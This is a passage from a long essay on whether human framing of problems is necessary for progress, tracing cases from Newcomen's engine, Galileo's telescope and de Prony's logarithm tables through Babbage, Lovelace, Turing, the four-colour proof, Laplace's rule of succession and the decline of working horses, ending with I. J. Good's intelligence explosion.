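Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then drove the piston down, which pulled up the pump rods at the other end of a rocking beam. According to Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who worked on early Newcomen engines, the cold jet began as an accident. Newcomen had been cooling the cylinder from outside when water broke through a flaw in the metal, and the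 steam condensed so suddenly that the piston slammed down. If the story is true, nobody planned the engine's most important feature, but Newcomen was trying to make the piston move and recognised at once that the leak had done it.

More than a century passed before anyone produced a general theory of such engines. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a given quantity of heat could yield, and whether using a substance other than steam would change the answer. He showed that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. Around 1850, physicists put this result in the form now used, in which an engine can turn at most 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold parts, measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C this is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent. Newcomen's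 engines converted 1 per cent at most. Newcomen could not have known how far they were below the limit, because the concepts needed to state the question did not yet exist.

Mine owners had a cruder measure, the amount of water an engine raised for each bushel of coal. From 1811 a monthly report in Cornwall published this figure for many engines, so engineers could see which designs did best and copy them. Over the next three decades the average roughly tripled, largely because engineers used steam at higher pressure and let it expand in the cylinder. Like the students with the wheel, they had a score to go by and many earlier designs to work from. They reasoned about what they were doing, but they had no agreed theory of why these changes saved coal, and much of the improvement came before the theory that explains it.

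Before the steam engine, seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that the atmosphere has weight and that a vacuum can do work. An engine like Newcomen's would make little sense without those discoveries. The steam engine therefore shows that a machine can precede the theory that best explains it, but not that it can precede all science.

In *More than a tool*, Vacura (2025) argues that machines of this period amplified human power but that human will still controlled their every movement. "Every movement" goes too far, since Newcomen engines soon worked their own valves, and James Watt later fitted a governor that regulated the steam without an attendant. But Vacura is right that people set the machines' purpose. Mine owners wanted their flooding mines drained, and they had defined that much of the problem before the engine existed.

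### Where to point the telescope

The Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on the telescope in October 1608. He offered it as a device for seeing distant things, and its first admirers wanted it for war. In 1611 Johannes Kepler gave the first satisfactory account of how the lenses work together. By then the telescope had already raised new questions in astronomy.

On 7 January 1610 Galileo noticed three small stars in a line with Jupiter and took them for ordinary fixed stars. The following night all three lay to the west of the planet. According to the astronomical tables, Jupiter's motion should have left them to the east. He kept watching, found a fourth, and within about a week concluded that they were moving around Jupiter, though nobody had been wondering whether Jupiter had moons.

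The historian of science Derek de Solla Price thought science usually advances this way. In *Of Sealing Wax and String* (1984), he argued that the craft of making instruments opens up new fields, and that historians had exaggerated how much theories determine what scientists investigate. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar case in *Imagined Worlds* (1997). He distinguished revolutions driven by concepts, which explain old things in new ways, from those driven by tools, which uncover new things that need explaining. He counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions in five centuries and only about seven driven by concepts, including those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin and Einstein.

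Such counts depend on what one calls a revolution and which of its causes one names first. Even on Dyson's own description, somebody still has to explain the new things "that need explaining". But if he and Price are even roughly right, the tool often comes before the question, and Premise 2 has the order backwards in some of the most important cases.

Human intelligence mattered more in interpreting what the telescope showed than in choosing where to point it. Jupiter was bright and well placed in the evening sky, so Galileo needed no hypothesis about moons to look at it, and a telescope that swept the sky on a fixed schedule would have reached it eventually. But the three dots became a problem only because Galileo knew where the tables put Jupiter and saw that the dots were on the wrong side. The English astronomer Thomas Harriot drew the Moon through a telescope in the summer of 1609,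 before Galileo did, and his sketch shows little more than a ragged line between light and dark. He drew craters the next year, after Galileo had published his own observations. Harriot's first telescope was weak, which could explain some of the difference, but the change fits the view that he saw more once he knew what to look for.

What people saw through the telescope surprised them because they had expected something else. They still framed the questions, but after the tool arrived and in response to it.

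### Theories made out of tools

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the stronger claim that tools can supply concepts as well as surprises. In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), he argues that scientists who use a method every day come to think of their subject as working like that method, and that colleagues who use the same method accept the resulting theory more readily.

One of Gigerenzer's examples is the analysis of variance, a statistical technique that Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s, largely for agricultural trials. It divides the differences in, say, crop yields into parts due to the fertiliser, the plot and chance. By the 1950s it was a standard tool for psychologists. In 1967 Harold Kelley turned the method into a theory of the mind, proposing that ordinary people explain one another's behaviour in much the same way. If Mary laughs at a comedian, we ask whether other people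 laugh at him too, whether she laughs at every comedian and whether she laughs at this one each time. We then assign the cause to whatever the laughter varies with. Gigerenzer and others have described a similar change with the computer, which psychologists first used as a tool and later adopted as a model of the mind.

The concepts used to state a problem are part of its framing, so if Gigerenzer is right, part of a framing can come from a tool designed for an unrelated purpose. Fisher devised the analysis of variance with fields in mind, not Mary and the comedian. But it was already full of human concepts, and Kelley still had to notice the resemblance and find it illuminating. So although the example shows that people don't always get their concepts by studying the problem in front of them, it doesn't show that a tool can apply its own concepts to a new subject without people. Borrowed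 concepts also have the same drawback as the inherited theories in Lille, because a psychologist who sees the mind as a statistician may overlook whatever the statistics leave out.

### The same invention more than once

Lipperhey did not get his patent, partly because others in the Netherlands said within weeks that they could make the same device. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 article by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention depends on able people and on the existing stock of knowledge and tools. Ability is always fairly common, so once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, someone is likely to make the invention.

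Some of the pairs on the list found related things rather than the same thing, and some of the inventors may have heard more about each other's work than they admitted. A list of coincidences also doesn't show how many inventions only one person thought of. Even so, 148 cases are too many to attribute to loose definitions, and they make it hard to believe that nobody would have invented calculus if Newton had died in infancy.

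An invention can depend very little on any one person and still depend on the group working on it. Suppose that 100 people are working on a problem and that each has a 3 per cent chance of solving it within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95.2 per cent. With one person fewer it is still 95.1 per cent, but with nobody working on the problem it is zero.

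Leibniz could stand in for Newton, but he was another human with a similar education, working on problems that mathematicians across Europe were already discussing. Simultaneous invention is evidence that humans can substitute for one another. It doesn't show whether anything else could substitute for all of them, because in 1922 only humans were trying to invent things.

### Wanting a result and keeping what works

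Framing involves several abilities that usually go together, but these cases separate them. The wheel experiments show that people can come close to the best setting of a device without fully or correctly understanding it. Newcomen's leak and Jupiter's moons didn't require foresight, because each provided something important before anyone was looking for it. Gigerenzer's psychologists did not have to derive their concepts from the problem they were studying, and inventions made independently by several people did not depend on a particular genius.

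In all of these cases, someone still wanted a result and kept what produced it. The students wanted faster wheels, the mine owners wanted less water, and Galileo wanted to know what the dots were. Cold water entering a hot cylinder is just a fault unless someone wants the piston to move. If Premise 2 means only that human wants decided which accidents people kept, it is consistent with all of these cases, but it is a much weaker claim than it seemed when framing included insight.

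Improvement without understanding may not be specific to humans. Derex describes an experiment in which homing pigeons flew home in pairs, and researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. Over these generations the routes grew more direct, until the birds outperformed pairs whose members never changed. The pigeons were trying to get home, and successive pairs kept what worked. Biological evolution can produce improvements without even a goal. A carnivore's teeth use the same physical effect as a stone blade, and they improved because animals with better teeth left more offspring.

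The pigeons' routes, however, can improve only until they are straight, and a better route does not lead the birds to want anything new. People who used steam engines to drain mines went on to want engines that could turn mills, and then engines that could pull trains. Derex suggests that human culture may remain open-ended because people can create goals and draw analogies between domains. If so, finding new goals for existing tools is the part of framing most clearly limited to humans in the historical record.

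## What calculating machines took over and what they left to people

If the human part of progress lies in choosing goals and framing problems, the history of calculation should show it clearly. Before machines did much of the calculating, people divided it among themselves, step by step, and left records of who did what.

### Logarithms made like pins

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*, so astronomers, surveyors and navigators long relied on printed tables of them. In the 1790s France was adopting decimal measures, including a right angle divided into 100 parts instead of 90. The old trigonometric tables didn't fit the new angles, so the government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who ran the national land survey, for new ones. It also wanted logarithms of the whole numbers up to 200,000, twice as far as the largest existing tables went,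 and intended the result to be the most impressive monument to calculation ever conceived.

De Prony doubted he would live long enough to finish the tables by the usual methods. He recalled in *On the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometric Tables* (1824) that he then happened to open Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour. The chapter uses pin-making as its example, and de Prony decided to manufacture logarithms like pins.

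He set up three groups. Four or five eminent mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated a few fundamental numbers. Seven or eight planners, who were experienced calculators, turned the formulas into starting values and wrote these on the top line of large sheets ruled with 100 lines. Some 70 or 80 adders then completed the other 99 lines. Each adder did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day and did not need to know what a logarithm was. In less than two years the groups produced about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most 1 per cent came directly from formulas.

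De Prony had everything calculated twice and noticed that the sheets with the fewest mistakes came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". That description may be unfair to them, but his observation suggests that understanding the tables did not help workers fill them in.

None of the three groups chose the problem. The government had already decided to have the tables made, partly for practical use and partly for prestige, before the mathematicians at the top chose the formulas.

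### Why addition is enough

The adders used the method of differences. A simple case is the formula *x*² + *x* + 41, which Charles Babbage later used to try out a small calculating engine. In the table below, the first differences are the gaps between successive values, and the second differences are the gaps between successive first differences.

| *x* | *x*² + *x* + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
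|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 2 |

Someone has to use the formula to get the top line. After that, each new line takes two additions and no squaring. To go from *x* = 4 to *x* = 5, you add the first difference to the value (61 + 10 = 71) and the second difference to the first difference (10 + 2 = 12).

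This works because neighbouring values always differ by 2*x* + 2, which contains no square, and neighbouring differences always differ by 2. Each round of subtraction lowers the highest power of *x* by one, so any formula built from whole powers of *x* eventually gives a constant difference. Logarithms are not formulas of this kind, but such a formula can match them very closely over a short stretch. De Prony's groups used five orders of differences for most of their 14-place logarithms. Because the match slowly worsens, the planners had to supply fresh starting values at regular intervals.

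The values in the table are all prime, and the formula continues to give primes through *x* = 39. At *x* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Mathematicians knew about this run of primes before Babbage built his engine, but someone adding down the column would have no reason to notice it. The additions are the same whether or not the results are prime, so the idea of checking for primes has to come from outside the procedure.

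### Ninety-six calculators and twelve

In an 1822 letter to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, Babbage proposed to replace the adders with a machine, the Difference Engine. Columns of numbered wheels would hold the value and its differences, and the machine would add each column to the next. His small model produced 30 values of *x*² + *x* + 41, with 82 digits in all, in two and a half minutes. He also wanted a full engine to set its own type, because printers introduced so many errors. A friend had corrected more than 500 mistakes in one set of French astronomical tables.

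Babbage estimated that with his calculating engine, a project like de Prony's would need 12 people instead of 96. The engine would replace all the adders. Most of the planners would stay because the engine still needed starting values, though it could run much longer before needing new ones. Only one or two mathematicians would be needed because the formulas were already in print, a saving that had nothing to do with the engine.

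Babbage's *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832) sets out a principle behind the proposal. Dividing work into steps lets an employer pay for exactly as much skill as each step requires. It also separates out the steps that need hardly any skill, which Babbage thought a machine could do.

Babbage never finished a full-size engine, and calculating machines spread slowly. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes their arrival at the office of the British *Nautical Almanac* around 1930. Until then, the superintendent could tell one man to "do the Moon transit" and receive the finished pages four or five months later. With the machines, six or seven people shared the job and followed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing the work took 20 to 30 per cent of the total effort, but the new methods were at least 20 per cent cheaper overall.

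Daston therefore thinks that de Prony's planners deserve more attention than his adders. The planners broke mathematics into steps that someone could follow without understanding it, and for decades machines increased the demand for that skill. Machines eventually took over much of this work too. In 1957 IBM released FORTRAN, a programming language that came with a program to translate a scientist's formulas into detailed machine instructions.

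### Thought that went in beforehand

Something can replace human thinking without itself thinking. *Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace 2020) gives some everyday examples. A person toasting bread over a fire has to watch its colour and keep adjusting, whereas a toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable heat source for a set time. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits, but a person using a mould doesn't need that knowledge because it is built into the mould's shape.

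Grace explains the pattern by how often a problem recurs. People have a flexible intelligence that they can use on whatever comes up, but if the same problem comes up often enough, it becomes worth getting an inflexible object that happens to suit it. The method of differences is like a mould for numbers. Setting it up for three logarithms would waste effort, but it was the only practical way to calculate 200,000.

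Both sides of the argument can use this. Those who think human intelligence is necessary can argue that the thought went into the design of the toaster, while their opponents can reply that people's use of intelligence for a task doesn't show that the task requires it. Adding up columns once looked like clear evidence of a mind at work, but machines took it over, and the same might happen with framing.

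The opponent's point is logically sound, but Grace's examples give it limited support because they are all tasks that recur in nearly the same form. A machine built for one of these tasks, like a toaster, can't do a different one. Choosing a new problem is hardly ever the same task twice. If something does replace people in choosing problems, it will probably have to be flexible too, and much less like a single-purpose machine.

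### Lovelace's objection

Babbage's later design, the Analytical Engine, would have been far more flexible than the Difference Engine. It was to take its instructions from punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns on Jacquard looms. Ada Lovelace translated an article about it and added long notes. In these *Notes by the Translator* (1843), she wrote that the Difference Engine could "do nothing but add" and that "a human head" had to calculate its starting numbers. The Analytical Engine would need only the right sequence of operations, even for a calculation that nobody had ever carried out. She thought it might even compose music, if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

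Her objection comes in the last note, where she warns against exaggerated hopes: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." In her view, it could carry out any instructions people knew how to give it and follow a line of mathematical analysis, but it could not anticipate new truths.

This combines two claims, that the engine needs orders and that nothing new can come out of it. The first is true of the design, but the second does not follow from it, and Lovelace herself had given a reason to doubt it. In an earlier note she observed that people could make up arbitrary laws for a series, run them on the engine, and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She dismissed this as a philosophical amusement because she thought the results would hardly ever be useful. On her own account, then, the engine lacked a way to tell which new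 results were worth having more than it lacked a way to produce them.

Lovelace also expected the engine to change mathematics indirectly. People would have to rearrange formulas to prepare them for the engine, and this would lead them to see the subject differently. Gigerenzer later said something similar about statistics and psychology. In both accounts, people arrive at the new view themselves, though the tool influences how they frame the subject.

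### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave several answers to "Lady Lovelace's Objection." One was that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, then Babbage's could have too. Turing had no machine that could originate anything, and his argument doesn't prove that one is possible. But it means the objection can't depend on the Engine being built from cogs and cards. To support structural necessity, the objection would have to hold for every possible program, and Lovelace gave no argument for that.

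He also considered the claim that a machine can never do anything "really new", and asked how people could be certain that their own original work had not grown from seeds planted by their teachers. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects original work to come from nothing, but it leaves open whether a given machine can do what a well-taught scientist does.

Turing's best-known reply was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had guessed what they would do instead of working it out. He blamed the view that machines cannot surprise us on the assumption that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He was right to reject that assumption, since de Prony's mathematicians knew the formulas without knowing the 2.3 million numbers that followed from them.

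Surprise is still weak evidence of origination, since a roll of the dice can surprise people too. In the same paper, Turing imagines searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that counts up from 51 will find 81 on its thirty-first try, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The answer might surprise the person who set the problem, but the machine had no part in deciding to look for such a number. Turing expected critics to attribute his surprise to a creative act of his own, and replied that being surprised takes just as much creativity when the source is a person or a book. That is true, but it shows only that surprise is a poor test of origination in people as well.

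Turing's argument from learning is a much better reply. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine, so it would be strange to say that the machine could do only what we know how to order it to do. Modern machine learning supports his argument, since engineers who train a language model cannot write down the rules by which it answers a question.

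This answers Lovelace's objection as she worded it, but a similar one remains. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". As long as a teacher supplies the criterion, a person is deciding what counts as success, which is part of framing. Turing wondered whether a machine could go further and behave like an atomic pile above its critical size, with one idea from outside setting off many more. He admitted that this analogy was not an argument.

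### Four colours

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ. Mapmakers didn't need the result, because they had more than four colours and no reason to use fewer, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Mathematicians worked on the question anyway, until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of computers.

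Alfred Kempe, a barrister, devised the plan of the proof in 1879. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and consider one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, removing that country leaves a smaller map, which needs only four colours. The country can then be put back and given a colour that its neighbours don't use. The whole map therefore needs only four colours, so the smallest five-colour map cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement *reducible* if an argument of this general kind rules it out. They call a list of arrangements *unavoidable* if every map must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable list containing only reducible arrangements would prove the theorem. Kempe had a list of four, but Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that his argument for a country with five neighbours was wrong.

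The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch later found a way to produce unavoidable lists. Each country starts with a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. On the maps that matter for the proof, these charges always add up to 12. Moving charge between countries according to some rule doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. The places where that can happen form an unavoidable list.

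On a map where every country has at least five neighbours, each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and the total is always positive. A simple rule moves 1/5 from each country with five neighbours to every neighbour that has seven or more. This leaves the total unchanged, so some country must end with a positive charge. A country with five neighbours does so only if it touches one with five or six. A country with six stays at 0. A country with eight starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative, as do larger ones. A country with seven starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, in which case two of those six must touch. So every such map contains either two touching countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five neighbours touching one with six. Neither arrangement is reducible,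 so Appel and Haken needed a much more elaborate rule.

They began in 1972 with a program that applied such rules. They studied its output, changed the rules and ran it again. By 1975, they wrote, the program "began to surprise us" by combining the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than their own. Kowalski writes in *Power Tools* that people's relation to their tools changes when a tool starts to take over decisions its user used to make, and this program had reached that point.

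But Appel and Haken worked out the final rule by hand. Later in 1975 the program needed such large changes that they abandoned it and went through some 10,000 cases themselves. Computers still did the more routine work of testing whether arrangements were reducible. The results showed where the rule was failing, and Appel and Haken modified it about 500 times. The finished proof used 1,482 reducible arrangements, and the work took 1,200 hours of computer time. The journal's referees checked the rule from Appel and Haken's notes, but used a separate program to check the reducible arrangements.

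In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument. A traditional proof is convincing, can be put into formal steps, and is surveyable, meaning roughly that a person can go through it and check it. Nobody could check the computer's part of this proof that way, so confidence in it depends on evidence that a physical machine worked properly, as in an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first mathematical theorem that people knew only through experience, and that the concept of proof would have to change.

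Paul Teller answered that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An argument too long for anyone to follow may be hard to trust, but it is still a proof in the old sense if every step is right. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that long calculations by hand also rest on experience, since people have to trust that whoever did them made no mistakes. The history of Appel and Haken's proof supports Detlefsen and Luker. The most serious error reported in it, which Ulrich Schmidt found in the 1980s, was in the part done by hand, and Appel and Haken corrected it. In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a more convincing proof would need more use of the computer, "not less".

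Even if Tymoczko was right about how people know the theorem, his objection doesn't show that the machine needed them for its part of the work. If anything, people depended on the machine. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) states that every correct proof so far has used computers. Its own proof uses more than 8,200 reducible arrangements, none of which a human needs to look at.

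Earlier proofs showed that every map contains at least one place where it can be simplified. Inoue and colleagues also asked whether every map contains many such places, well apart from one another, because one could then simplify them all at once and colour large maps much faster. Nothing in the computer output for the earlier proofs prompted this search for a faster method. The number of steps now grows roughly as *n* log *n* for a map of *n* countries, compared with *n*² for the best earlier method. For a million countries, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Computers went through the cases, while the team concentrated on what it calls the "high-level design of the analysis".

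Calculating machines took over execution and part of the planning, but the choice of problem stayed with people: the French government, Guthrie, and mathematicians who were not satisfied with one reducible arrangement. People also chose the problem in a more recent case. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026, after people had been trying to prove it for more than half a century. But calculators were never candidates for choosing problems. Babbage designed his engine to replace the adders, and hardly anyone tried to build a machine that would search for new problems until researchers began to write discovery programs, around the time of Appel and Haken's proof.

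## What an unbroken historical record can prove

Suppose that every tool up to the pocket calculator worked on a problem that some person had framed, leaving aside doubts about the oldest stone tools and about tools that arrived before the questions they helped to answer. To conclude that this is necessary, a defender of the argument from tools has to show that all future tools will be the same, and also that they could not be otherwise. The first claim can be true without the second. A coin that is tossed three times, lands heads each time and is then melted down never lands tails, but it could have.

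Turing thought that people often confused what machines had been like so far with what machines must be like. He listed things they said no machine would ever do, such as have initiative or learn from experience, and noted that they usually offered no support. He suspected that they had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. But many of the limits came from the very small storage capacity of those machines, so there was no reason to expect the limits to last. He compared this induction to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

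In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) also blamed "primitive scientific induction" for most scientists of Turing's day dismissing intelligent machines. People at conferences often remarked that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. Good thought this remark had begun to lose its force by 1962, because computers could play draughts and prove simple theorems, sometimes better than their programmers would have. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If OA = OB, the triangle AOB is congruent to its mirror image BOA, so the angles at A and B are equal. The proof refuted a narrower generalisation about machines but not Premise 2, because people had still chosen the theorem.

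### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident someone should be that an unbroken run will continue in the next case. If the first *n* cases all fit a pattern, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, after ten cases and 99.9 per cent after 1,000.

This rule of succession assumes that every case has the same unknown chance *p* of fitting the pattern, independently of the others, and that all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely before any cases come in. For a given *p*, the probability of *n* fitting cases in a row is *p*ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* + 1 cases in a row, the average is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives Laplace's formula.

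Applying Laplace's rule of succession to tools assumes that the probability *p* is the same for every tool. The next tool would then be as likely to depend on human intelligence as a stone axe was, which is what people dispute about AI. After applying the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, Laplace himself acknowledged that anyone who understood what governs the days would have far better grounds for expecting another sunrise. It is also unclear what to count. The number of cases, *n*, runs to hundreds of thousands if every handaxe is a separate case, but is much smaller if only kinds of tool count.

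Even if we grant its assumptions, the rule cannot show that a pattern will always hold. The chance that the next *m* cases will all fit is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 cases without an exception, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 1,001/2,001, or about 50 per cent, and it falls towards zero as *m* grows. Someone who reasons this way should therefore be almost sure that the next tool will be downstream, but also that some later tool will not be.

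That odd result arises because Laplace's starting point gives no weight to the possibility that *p* is exactly 1. A defender of necessity can fix this by giving "every tool is downstream" an initial probability of 50 per cent and spreading the other 50 per cent evenly over all values of *p*. After 1,000 cases the odds in favour of the law are 1,001 to 1. They are so high only because the alternative includes possibilities nobody believes, such as that half, or even nine in ten, of tools like axes and abacuses would frame their own problems.

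### Two explanations of the same record

The serious alternative is historical centrality, on which people framed every problem because nothing else around could do it. To compare this with structural necessity, one can use Bayes's theorem in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if necessity is true ÷ probability of the evidence if only centrality is true)

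If human framing is structurally necessary, the probability of the record up to the calculator is 1. If human framing is only historically central, the probability is still very close to 1, since looms and calculators could not frame problems. Because the two probabilities are nearly equal, the record barely changes the odds between the two views. Someone who began undecided should therefore still be undecided after going through every tool from the axe to the calculator.

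A defender of necessity could object that this lets the alternative off too lightly. If something else can take over framing, one might have expected it to take over at least part of the work at some point before the calculator. Suppose, then, that historical centrality gave only a 0.5 probability to a record with no such partial transfers. Dividing 1 by 0.5 gives odds of 2 to 1 for necessity, or a probability of about 67 per cent. The result depends heavily on this one number:

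| Probability of the record if humans were only central | Odds for necessity, starting from even | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

To become 95 per cent sure of necessity in this way, a defender would have to believe that a substitute, if possible, would almost certainly have appeared before the calculator. That is hard to believe, because Babbage never finished his engines and hardly anyone tried to build a machine that looked for problems until the 1970s. Even a probability of 0.5 that a substitute would have appeared by then is probably too high.

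The same lack of a substitute explains all twenty tools, so they were not independent chances for a substitute to appear. Applying the 0.5 to each tool separately would therefore be a mistake, and would give odds of 2²⁰ to 1, which is over a million to one. If a shop sells only tea, its first twenty customers will all buy tea, and the owner learns very little from this about whether they would have preferred coffee.

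The even starting odds are also questionable. Structural necessity rules out every possible substitute, so a cautious person might start with odds of 1 to 9 in its favour. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 per cent. But someone who defines progress as requiring human framing is certain of structural necessity from the start, so the record is irrelevant to them.

### Evidence that would discriminate

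Cases become informative once a serious nonhuman candidate for framing scientific problems exists, because the two hypotheses then predict different things. Suppose each such candidate has a 20 per cent chance of framing a problem without people if humans are only historically central, and no chance if they are necessary. The probability that ten independent candidates would all fail is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, if humans are only historically central, and 1 if they are necessary. Ten failures would therefore move even odds to about 9 to 1 in favour of necessity. A single clear success would refute the necessity hypothesis.

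We would therefore learn more from ten such failures than from all the tools up to the calculator. The designs would have to be quite different, though, since ten versions of one program may share a single flaw. People would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a candidate and as a success. Otherwise one side could dismiss every failure by saying the machine was never a real substitute, and the other could explain away every success by crediting the machine's builders.

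### What happened to horses

Economists have argued for decades about a similar inference from history. Many people expected new machines always to raise the demand for human labour because they had done so for some two centuries. But the economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1982 that past experience might no longer be a reliable guide, because machines were starting to do mental work (Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In a 1983 chapter, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors had first reduced and then eliminated.

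Horses had outlasted many predictions of their end. A horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, so some people expected canals to reduce the need for horses, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Instead, cheaper transport led people to send far more goods. Railways did destroy the coach services that competed with them. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did in 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

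The number of horses in America rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026). By 1960 only about three million were left. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee) puts the decline since the start of the century at nearly 88 per cent, while the essay on horse employment puts it at 70 per cent from the peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. Canals and railways had replaced horses in some tasks and created work for them in others, but engines eventually replaced them in nearly all. This was not obvious at first. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses, and in 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

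By 1900 horses had been central to the English economy for at least 600 years. Counting each year as a case, Laplace's rule would have given a 601/661, or 91 per cent, chance that they would stay central for the next 60. That estimate would have been misleading because it leaves out the fact that mattered, that the internal combustion engine could do most of what a horse did.

So a long and unbroken central role doesn't prove necessity. But horses never set the goals. The farmer decided which field to plough and when it was done, and the horse, like the tiler's calculator, only helped carry out the task. When the tractor replaced the horse, the farmer went on making those decisions. The horse's decline shows that one means of carrying out a goal can replace another, but it gives no direct evidence that anything can replace whoever sets the goals.

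Leontief applied the comparison to workers who follow specific instructions, not to science. At the end of the chapter he exempted creative imagination, "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines", without which he thought neither art nor science could advance. He gave no argument for the exemption. He may only have been generalising from the machines he had seen by 1983, the kind of reasoning he had rejected for other work.

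Brynjolfsson and McAfee list further differences, including that people can own capital, vote and revolt. People could use these powers to keep human scientists in charge of research. But if human scientists kept their place only because voters insisted on it, they would not be structurally necessary.

Many economists also reject the comparison for ordinary jobs, and the steady rise in unemployment that Leontief feared did not come. In Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, Brad DeLong replies that someone could have offered horses the same reassurances a century ago. Albrecht accepts that a perfect substitute that was even slightly cheaper would displace human labour entirely, but he doubts that AI will become a perfect substitute across the whole economy. He calculates that if AI took over 85 per cent of spending and people made up 30 per cent of the value of the rest, labour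 would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of the total (0.15 × 0.30). His examples include elder care and live performance. People might well keep paying for those while machines did all the research, so employment is a poor guide to who is needed for progress.

Being relatively better at something does not guarantee that people will still be needed, although it is a common reassurance that they always will be better at something in this sense. The essay on horse employment shows why a relative advantage didn't keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or move five ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and if it ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to move ten more ton-miles. But if feeding the horse costs more than those ten ton-miles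 earn, the farmer does better without it. Likewise, people might be relatively better at framing problems than at calculating, and a machine might still do both without them.

### The last invention

The record of tools can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby observed that people had been using far more physical power than their own muscles could supply for over a century, and asked why machines should not surpass human brains as well. The best-known version of the idea is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded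 that this would produce an "intelligence explosion" and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's argument and the case for necessity share the premise that every tool came from intelligence. If that is true, a tool with the same intelligence could make further tools itself.

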